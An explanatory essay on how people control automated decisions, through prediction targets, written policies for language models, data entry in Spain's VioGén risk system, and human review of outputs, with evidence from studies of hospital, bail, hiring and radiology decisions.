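A model trained on past cases needs a target, the outcome it learns to predict. People choose the target, and training determines which facts predict it and how much each one counts. At the bank, the target could be whether a borrower defaults or whether a borrower ever misses a payment. A freelance worker who often pays late but always pays in full is a good risk under the first target and a bad risk under the second. Changing the threshold can't fully correct a poorly chosen target, because it moves the cut-off without changing how the model ranks people.

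In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. There was a reasonable case for predicting cost, since sicker patients usually cost more, insurance records measure costs well, and the programme was partly meant to save money.

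The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctors considered whether to enrol them. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, so they could compare patients with the same score.

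At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

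The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to factors such as mistrust and doctors' biases. The algorithm treated lower spending as a sign of lower need. It did not use race as an input, so banning race, as the bank banned postcodes, would not have helped.

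Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on different targets, and tested them on a third of the patients whom they had kept out of the training:

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
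| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was fairly good at finding patients who scored high on the two measures it was not trained to predict, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have justified any of the three targets. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large with one target as with another.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later paper on what health workers need to know about AI, cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. That caution is fair for the exact percentages, but the manufacturer found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers,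 the manufacturer tried changing only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has since turned this lesson into a routine question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It uses health costs as its example of an inappropriate proxy. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models already in use will give biased results. Even a good method would need some record of the outcome people care about. The researchers in the hospital study could show the problem with the proxy only because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the bills.

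### Written instructions

A language model can apply a policy that people write in ordinary prose. The bank might instruct one to refuse applicants who seem unable to afford the repayments, but to allow for temporary hardship. The managers control the wording, and the model interprets it in each case, including how long hardship can last and still count as temporary. This is the least direct of the four methods, though it may feel the most direct because the managers can describe what they want in their own words.

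This flexibility is useful because a language model given the student's payslips might recognize that she earned all her income in one half of the year, which Robodebt's averaging could not detect. But a language model may also overlook an instruction or interpret it differently on the next file, whereas ordinary software applies a coded rule the same way every time.

Yao and colleagues tested for this in *τ-bench* (2024), where a model acts as a customer-service agent with a written company policy to follow and a simulated customer to help. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail tasks, its chance of getting the same task right eight times in a row was below 25 per cent. Some of the failures were mistakes other than breaches of policy. The inconsistency is more worrying than the overall failure rate for anyone who wants to use a model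 to apply a rule, since two applicants with identical files should get identical answers.

Models may also miss some of the rules in a long policy. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. Given all 500, even the best model included only 68 per cent of them, and the models tended to favour those that came earlier in the list. Few lenders have 500 rules for one decision, and newer models have probably improved on both results. But including a keyword is much simpler than making allowance for temporary hardship, and easier to check.

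A bank that wanted to rely on written instructions could test them by having the model apply them several times to old files on which its officers agree, and looking for answers that are wrong or that change between runs. It could also put its firmest prohibitions in ordinary code, so that they don't depend on how the model interprets them. Developers do much the same when they limit AI agents to a list of permitted actions.

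### Changing the rule or changing one result

People can change any of these rules, but doing so takes more foresight than correcting a single result. An officer who overturns one refusal needs to understand one file, while managers who raise the threshold from 20 to 30 change the answer for 60 people in every 1,000 and have to predict what will happen to applicants they have never seen. Control exercised in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, requires this kind of prediction.

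Herrmann attributes the extra effort to how much planning a change requires and how soon its results appear. In his example of an automated warehouse, a user who holds back one order until a storm has passed only has to decide when to release it. Holding back every order of a certain type until a supplier updates its warranties is harder, because the user has to anticipate orders that don't exist yet and will learn only later whether the change was wise. Herrmann also counts short commands to a system, such as "consider the availability of staff", among the easier interventions. That seems right for a command about the current case, but a standing instruction to a language model also applies to future cases, so its effects are as hard to foresee as those of any other rule. Herrmann derived his grades of intervention from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions,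 and did not test them by experiment.

Past records can help people predict some effects of changing a decision threshold. For example, if a bank lends only to applicants who score below 20 and wants to lower that threshold to 9, it can look up how borrowers who scored between 9 and 20 repaid their loans. It has no repayment records for people who scored between 20 and 30, so it would have to try lending to some of them before raising the threshold to 30.

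Another precaution is to make changes temporary. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking near slip roads, where cars pulling in ahead can trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the braking for a preset time. A bank could likewise adopt a new threshold that automatically reverts to the old one after a month unless managers renew it.

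Correcting cases one at a time takes less foresight, but the health-care study suggests that it may leave most of the error in place. The doctors there could use their own judgment about whom to enrol, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent.

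## How people supply and correct the input data

People supply the examples and judgments that an automated system learns from, and later the facts of each new case. At the fictional bank, an employee labels last year's loans for training, and a clerk copies each new applicant's income from a payslip. If the clerk mistypes the income, the applicant can point out the error, but will never see the old loan files.

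### Labels and comparisons

Suppose the bank wants a model that identifies wages among the payments on an applicant's bank statement. Clerks label several thousand old payments as wages or not, and the model is trained on these labels to find patterns that separate the two groups. Managers chose what the model should identify, but the clerks decide which of the example payments count as wages. If they label a waiter's tips as wages, the model will probably do the same.

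Labellers make mistakes even in the datasets that researchers rely on most. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten datasets that the field uses to test models. Software flagged labels that looked wrong, and paid reviewers checked them and found that about half were wrong. This put the average error rate at 3.3 per cent, and the rate for the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 6 per cent. These are minimum figures because the reviewers did not check the labels that the software passed.

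Labelling is slow, so developers may use active learning, in which the model selects the examples with the least certain predictions for people to label. Suppose a partly trained model gives three payments probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10 of being wages. A clerk would probably just confirm the model's predictions for the first and last. The model therefore selects the payment at 0.55, which is close to an even chance, trains on the clerk's answer and selects again.

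Active learning saves the clerks' time but gives them less say over what they judge. If the payment at 0.10 is actually wages that a small employer pays in an unusual way, the model is wrong with high confidence, so it doesn't send the payment to a clerk. Developers can catch some of these mistakes by also having the clerks label a few randomly chosen payments.

Some judgments have no fact behind them to check. If the bank uses a language model to draft its refusal letters, people may find it hard to give a letter a mark out of 100 but easy to say which of two letters is better. Preference comparison turns such choices into scores. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two letters have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

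*P* = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and *P* is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result, because *P* depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people keep picking the second letter, the gap shrinks and then reverses. Developers can then train the language model to write letters that score highly.

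The formula gives each letter one score. If half the annotators strongly prefer short letters and half strongly prefer detailed ones, the two kinds get equal scores, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Annotators often disagree. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare and write answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that these contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices.

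AI now labels some of the data. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than online workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The study measured accuracy against the labels of trained research assistants, so people still set the standard. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) went further by having a model compare answers for harmlessness using a short list of written principles. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but they now controlled the harmlessness comparisons through a few sentences that the model had to interpret, rather than through thousands of separate judgments.

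Developers who pay for human judgment may not be getting it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked online workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of them had used a language model. The estimate covers one small task that a chatbot does easily, but it suggests that developers cannot assume a paid annotator wrote the answer.

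### VioGén's questionnaire

Spain's VioGén system rates a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner, and its ratings depend heavily on how people enter the facts of a live case. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, and by January 2026 police had made more than eight million assessments and were following over 100,000 active cases, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026).

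An officer fills in the form after interviewing the woman and looking at other evidence. The form had 35 questions when The New York Times investigated the system in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). They include whether the man used a weapon, whether his aggression has escalated in the last six months and whether she has told him that she intends to leave. A formula combines the answers into a risk level. In *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the ministry psychologist Juan José López Ossorio described it to AlgorithmWatch as a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the items that studies have linked most closely to reoffending, but he declined to disclose the formula. Protection ranges from little more than follow-up calls at the lowest risk levels to a round-the-clock police guard at the highest.

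*Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), an order from Spain's security secretariat, sets out the current rules. Only police may complete the form, and they should try to check the victim's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself. They should also mark "not known" for as few answers as possible. But they have to finish an assessment before she leaves the station, and they may not have had time to find a witness by then. They can therefore redo the form until they send the case to court, within a limit of 72 hours, and only the last version counts. Reassessments follow at intervals ranging from three days for extreme risk to three months for some low-risk cases.

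Officers may raise the level that the formula produces if they have noticed signs of danger that the questions do not cover, but they may not lower it. This rule reflects a judgment that leaving a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who would have been safe. The formula does not learn from the answers, and its cut-off points stay where the ministry set them.

### Why officers rarely change the level

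Almost every account of VioGén reports that officers keep the computed level in 95 per cent of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, traces this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure a decade later, but that also predates the present protocol.

A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret. Officers may seldom need to change the result because the form captures nearly everything they know. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or be too busy to look further. One police union told The New York Times that in some places a single officer works with more than 100 victims. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many of the accepted levels were wrong and whether the officer had any sign of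 the error at the time.

Eticas could not find that out, because it had no access to the code or the data. It had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but this never took place. Instead, it used public sources and interviews, with help from a foundation for survivors of abuse. According to the group's summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80 per cent of the women interviewed reported problems with the system, and 35 per cent of women knew their risk score. Women who come through a survivors' foundation may not be typical. Still, the second figure points to a weakness, because a woman who does not know her score has little reason to ask which answers produced it. The 2025 protocol requires police to tell a woman her risk level and the most important indicators behind it when they agree a safety plan with her.

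The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them, and found that it had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk, the levels that brought the least help. That is 56 per cent of the deaths, but about 83 per cent of active cases had such ratings in 2024. If the share was similar in earlier years, women with higher ratings were killed at nearly four times the rate of the rest, even though they had more protection, so the ratings did help to identify women at greater risk. The ministry objects to judging the system by these cases, because some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and a different partner committed others.

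Some of the errors may have come from what the police recorded. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police noted in a report that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said the police never interviewed them. VioGén rated her at low risk, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The police have not released the completed assessment, so the public cannot tell which answers, if any, were wrong.

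### New questions for VioGén

Spain moved the system to a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The government announced a wider overhaul the following January. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police have to enter more information about her, The New York Times reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The protocol took effect at the end of June 2025. Removing the no-risk label may stop officers from treating a case as closed, but it does not make the answers more accurate. Requiring more information might improve their accuracy if officers have time to collect it.

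The ministry also planned to change the questions in 2026. El País reported that the new indicators would include digital violence, attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children, and that the ministry would drop some old indicators because they no longer predict anything. According to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026), a team at Miguel Hernández University has been retesting the variables, improving the forms and exploring whether AI would help, though the ministry has told the team that an algorithm must not decide alone. The ministry will choose which of the team's changes to adopt. In late November 2026, El Español's *Casi siete mujeres al día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (2026) still described the 2025 protocol as in force.

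Opinion on the reformed system is divided. In March 2026, the Comunidad de Madrid (2026), the capital's regional government, called for a review of the risk protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had low-risk ratings. Four deaths are too few to judge a system by, particularly one that rates most women low-risk. In their annual report, Spain's public prosecutors call the police assessments a decisive instrument for protecting victims, according to Infobae's *Fiscalía ve un "avance significativo" en uso de pulseras para maltratadores* (2026).

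To find out which answers predict another attack, researchers who revise the form usually rely on new police reports to identify the women who were attacked again. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues asked whether women born abroad suffer fewer repeat attacks or just go back to the police less often. Looking at women killed between 2015 and 2021, they found that victims with an earlier police report were five times as common among the foreign-born as among women born in Spain. If foreign-born women do report less, a formula fit to police records will underestimate their danger, much as the American hospital algorithm underestimated the needs of patients who spent less on care.

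Police can partly make up for missing reports by opening cases themselves. The university team's director told El Español that VioGén cannot act if women do not come forward, but the protocol requires police to assess the risk even without a complaint. According to El País, 25 to 30 per cent of new cases start without one.

### Wrong, shaded and unchecked entries

A single missing answer can change a result. A form much simpler than VioGén's might give 3 points for a weapon, 2 for recent escalation and a medium rating from 5 points upwards. A woman whose partner used a weapon and is growing more violent scores 5. If she is too frightened to mention the escalation, she scores 3 and gets a low rating, even though the formula has worked as designed. Questions that are ambiguous or asked at a bad moment can also lead to a wrong rating. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026)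 names both problems as ways VioGén's predictions could have gone wrong.

People also change the data they enter to get the score they want. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a bank where a computed rating decided each loan and officers' pay depended on how much they lent. When an application fell just short of the cut-off, officers tended to enter it again with different figures until it passed, so they kept much of their influence over the decision. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that many of the changes were not honest corrections.

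People can slant their answers more easily when they know the formula. Colombia used a household survey to score poverty and gave benefits to families below a set score. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores suddenly began to bunch on the eligible side of the cutoff around the time that local officials received the formula. This is a reason for the Spanish ministry to keep its formula secret, but a weak reason not to show it to an auditor in confidence. VioGén's officers can't openly lower a rating, but an officer who wanted a lower one could still answer "no" when the truth was "not known". The report sent to the court lists every answer, so a judge or lawyer could at least notice.

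Collecting data by machine keeps people from slanting it, but can also leave errors unchecked. Robodebt took its income figures straight from tax records. On the Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018, MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and did not compare its readings with those from a second sensor on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor MCAS used by about 21 degrees, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down when the aircraft was in no danger of stalling.

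People are often best placed to check the data about themselves. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on a study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About one in five disputed an error and got a correction, and 13 per cent saw their credit score change as a result. Lenders had no reason to suspect most of these errors, because a wrong debt looks the same in the file as a real one.

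### What only the person knows

People often know something about a case that the system has no record of, because no designer can write a question for every relevant fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula may predict quite reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction.

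A police officer who notices that a woman falls silent whenever her husband telephones can raise her risk level in VioGén. The protocol limits this power to signs outside the questionnaire, which also discourages officers from counting the same fact twice, once in an answer and again in the adjustment. Officers cannot lower the level, even when they have good reason to think it is too high. A box for notes would help only if somebody read the notes before deciding on protection, because the notes would not affect a formula that uses only the yes-or-no answers.

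Sometimes only the victim has the information the form asks for, and she may not feel able to disclose it. Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, told The New York Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her at low risk because she didn't tell the police everything. She said she was too afraid and ashamed, and knew some of the officers personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received constant protection. Victims' groups want psychologists or other trained specialists to lead the questioning, and every woman to have the right to bring someone she trusts.

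Even a person with the knowledge and power to act may defer to the score. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, although López Ossorio now calls attempted strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence in cases of physical violence. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye, and the judge refused a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

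When a form has no field for a relevant fact, people may be tempted to enter it in the wrong one. Suppose an applicant at the bank has a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, but the form asks only for current income. A sympathetic clerk could enter the future salary instead. The bank might make a better decision on that loan, but its records would contain a false income, and the next model would learn from it. If the form had a separate field for confirmed future earnings, the clerk could record the salary accurately, and the bank could later check whether applicants with such contracts repaid their loans.

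## How people accept, reject or change outputs

A clerk who enters an applicant's income affects the result before the software calculates it. A loan officer reviews the result afterwards and may accept it, reject it or override it with a different one. The value of that review depends on what the officer sees and when, what the officer is allowed to do, and what happens if the officer does nothing.

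### The steps of a review

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes their work. A hotline worker hears the caller's account and can look up hundreds of facts about the family in county records. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from those records. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or that somebody will report the family again.

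The worker then decides whether the family should be investigated, and may disregard the score. If the estimated risk of removal is 18 or more, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still leave the family uninvestigated with a supervisor's approval.

Bail judges have less information to work with. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges receive a report on each defendant before the bail hearing. The report contains two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, the facts behind the scores, and details that the algorithm ignores, such as a full description of the charges. Judges generally decide from this report and then announce the decision by video link, in a hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes. They can override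 the recommendation for any reason, but they rarely learn anything at the hearing that might lead them to do so.

The wording on the screen can also affect decisions. A bank could show its officer "23" or "23: refuse", and the second adds no information if the officer knows that the threshold is 20. In Kentucky, bail judges received recommendations along with the algorithm's predictions in some cases but not others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the judges' behaviour changed even where the predictions had not. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases somebody on official advice may expect less blame if that person goes on to commit a crime.

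If the bank sends refusal letters unless an officer stops them, an officer who reads a file and agrees with the refusal leaves the same record as one who never opens it. To know whether anyone is reviewing its decisions, the bank has to make officers record their agreement as well as their objections.

### Advice before or after the person's own judgment

A loan officer can see the system's recommendation at the start or end of a review. An officer who sees a recommendation to refuse at the start may read the payslips and bank statements mainly for signs that the applicant can't afford the loan. If the officer has to read the file and record a provisional answer first, the bank gets an independent opinion and can later see whether the recommendation changed it.

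In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Radiologists who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it than those who saw the AI's findings first, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording their own findings first did not make the task take longer.

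In this small experiment, asking the radiologists for their own judgment first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, which suggests that asking first does not necessarily improve review. Whether a bank should want more independent officers depends on how often they are right when they disagree with the system.

### When review reduces errors

A reviewer corrects some of the machine's mistakes and introduces new ones by overriding answers that were right. For a yes-or-no decision, the balance depends on three quantities:

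- *e*, the machine's error rate;
- *d*, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches;
- *f*, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

The errors that the reviewer misses make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the bank has replaced its model with a better one that gets only 5 per cent of 1,000 loan decisions wrong. An officer reviews them all, catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the correct decisions. The officer catches 20 of the 50 errors, leaving 30, and adds an average of 28.5 new errors by overriding some of the 950 correct decisions. The review therefore raises the total from 50 errors to an average of 58.5.

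This officer is 13 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, which sounds like good judgment. But right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the review still does harm. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer catches more of them than he or she introduces:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

More than half of the reviewer's overrides must be correct for review to reduce the total number of errors. Here the officer makes 48.5 overrides, of which 20, or 41 per cent, are correct. If the officer still wrongly overrode the same number of good decisions, they would have to catch 57 per cent of the errors to correct as many decisions as they spoil.

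The same officer would have a different effect on a better or worse machine:

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 before review | Errors after review (*d* = 40%, *f* = 3%) | *d*/*f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 35.7 | 99 |
| 5% | 50 | 58.5 | 19 |
| 10% | 100 | 87 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 144 | 4 |

For this officer, the break-even error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 7 per cent. If an organization improves its software but keeps the same review procedure, the software's error rate can fall below that level without the organization noticing that review is no longer useful, because the reviewers are working exactly as they did before.

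The formula counts all errors equally. By the bank's earlier figures, lending to a defaulter costs 10,000 and refusing a good borrower costs 1,000. If the 20 errors the officer caught were all loans to defaulters and the 28.5 new errors were all refusals of good borrowers, the review would save 200,000 and cost 28,500. With the opposite mix, it would save 20,000 and cost 285,000. This supports rules like VioGén's, which let officers raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, if wrongly raising it does much less damage than wrongly lowering it.

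A reviewer who accepts every output has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the review neither corrects errors nor adds any. It still costs money and may reassure people without reason.

### What happened when reviewers disagreed

Measuring *d* and *f* in real work is hard because an organization often doesn't learn what would have happened if it had decided differently. Three studies avoided this problem in different ways, and their results differ on how good reviewers are.

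The most encouraging evidence comes from the Allegheny hotline, where a software fault created an accidental experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions staff made up to December 2017. Their full data, which also covered the period before the tool was introduced, included 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice.

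Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled "mandatory", but 57 per cent of those labelled that way only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who visited the families tended to confirm these choices. Among the investigated families in that score range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the rest.

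Staff were much less successful at correcting scores that were too high, and did so noticeably only at the top of the scale. They still investigated most of the families wrongly labelled "mandatory". The study compares the staff with the scores a working tool would have shown, so it doesn't establish whether they could improve on a working tool.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how managers at 15 firms used an online test when recruiting for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The test was useful, since people hired after a workplace introduced it stayed about 25 per cent longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, the 445 managers in this analysis made 22 per cent of the exceptions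 they could have made.

Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average, or about 10 percentage points, hired people who stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time. If these managers had known something that the test missed, their exceptions should have led to better hires. The main weakness is that the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who took a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. They therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one and then hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds, and the passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that people hired as exceptions made up for leaving early by working faster.

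Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain one. The researchers wanted to know whether these overrides reduced misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from the records of judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score. They could apply those records to other judges' defendants because the court assigned cases more or less at random, which meant that defendants before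 a very lenient judge resembled those before a strict one.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

### Why some reviewers add value

The better and worse judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct,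 and too little to warnings court staff had noted in the report.

The worse judges were also more easily swayed by recent events. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but with only 62 judges, this is weak evidence about what makes a good reviewer.

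The hotline workers had an advantage over the judges and the recruiters because the errors they faced were visible. If the tool had counted a family's past investigations as zero, the correct number was still in the county's records, and the caller might also mention the investigations. Most prediction errors leave no such evidence. A defendant may look like a good risk and get a good rating from the algorithm but still miss his court date, and the judge could not have foreseen this from the report. This suggests that people will be more useful for catching bad data and broken software than for improving on a sound forecast.

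The workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who have always had a score would do as well. The recruiters, by contrast, generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had fewer chances to find out that their hunches were wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

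Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied the first form with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and placed them in the standard categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
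|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review formula also works here if *d* is the share of wrong suggestions that readers corrected and *f* is the share of right suggestions that they changed to wrong answers. Without review, 30 per cent of the 40 test mammograms would have been in the wrong category. At the rates in the table, the figure with review is about 38 per cent for inexperienced readers, 36 per cent for moderately experienced readers and 29 per cent for very experienced readers. Only the very experienced readers improved on the supposed AI, and only slightly.

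These numbers shouldn't be applied to hospitals. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the suggestions did not come from a real system, that they were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. There were also only five very experienced readers.

Studies with real AI have found similar effects, though experience sometimes gives more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the scans showed harmless features that the AI had marked as aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings alone, but in only 7 of 30 after seeing the AI's marks. The most experienced readers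 rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. Reviewers who check only what the system flags can't catch this kind of error.

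The problem extends to chatbots. In the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to Sánchez, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so the training did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

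People may be no more likely to follow wrong advice from a machine than from another person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. But an AI system's bad advice can affect more patients than a human adviser's, because the system can repeat it in every hospital that uses it.

### The effect of earlier reliance

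A reviewer who has relied on a system for months may be worse at catching its errors than one who is new to it. In research that Spatola (2026) describes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, people relied more over time on assistance that gave them direct answers than on assistance that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola's article is an opinion piece that summarizes his own research without figures, so it is evidence that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is.

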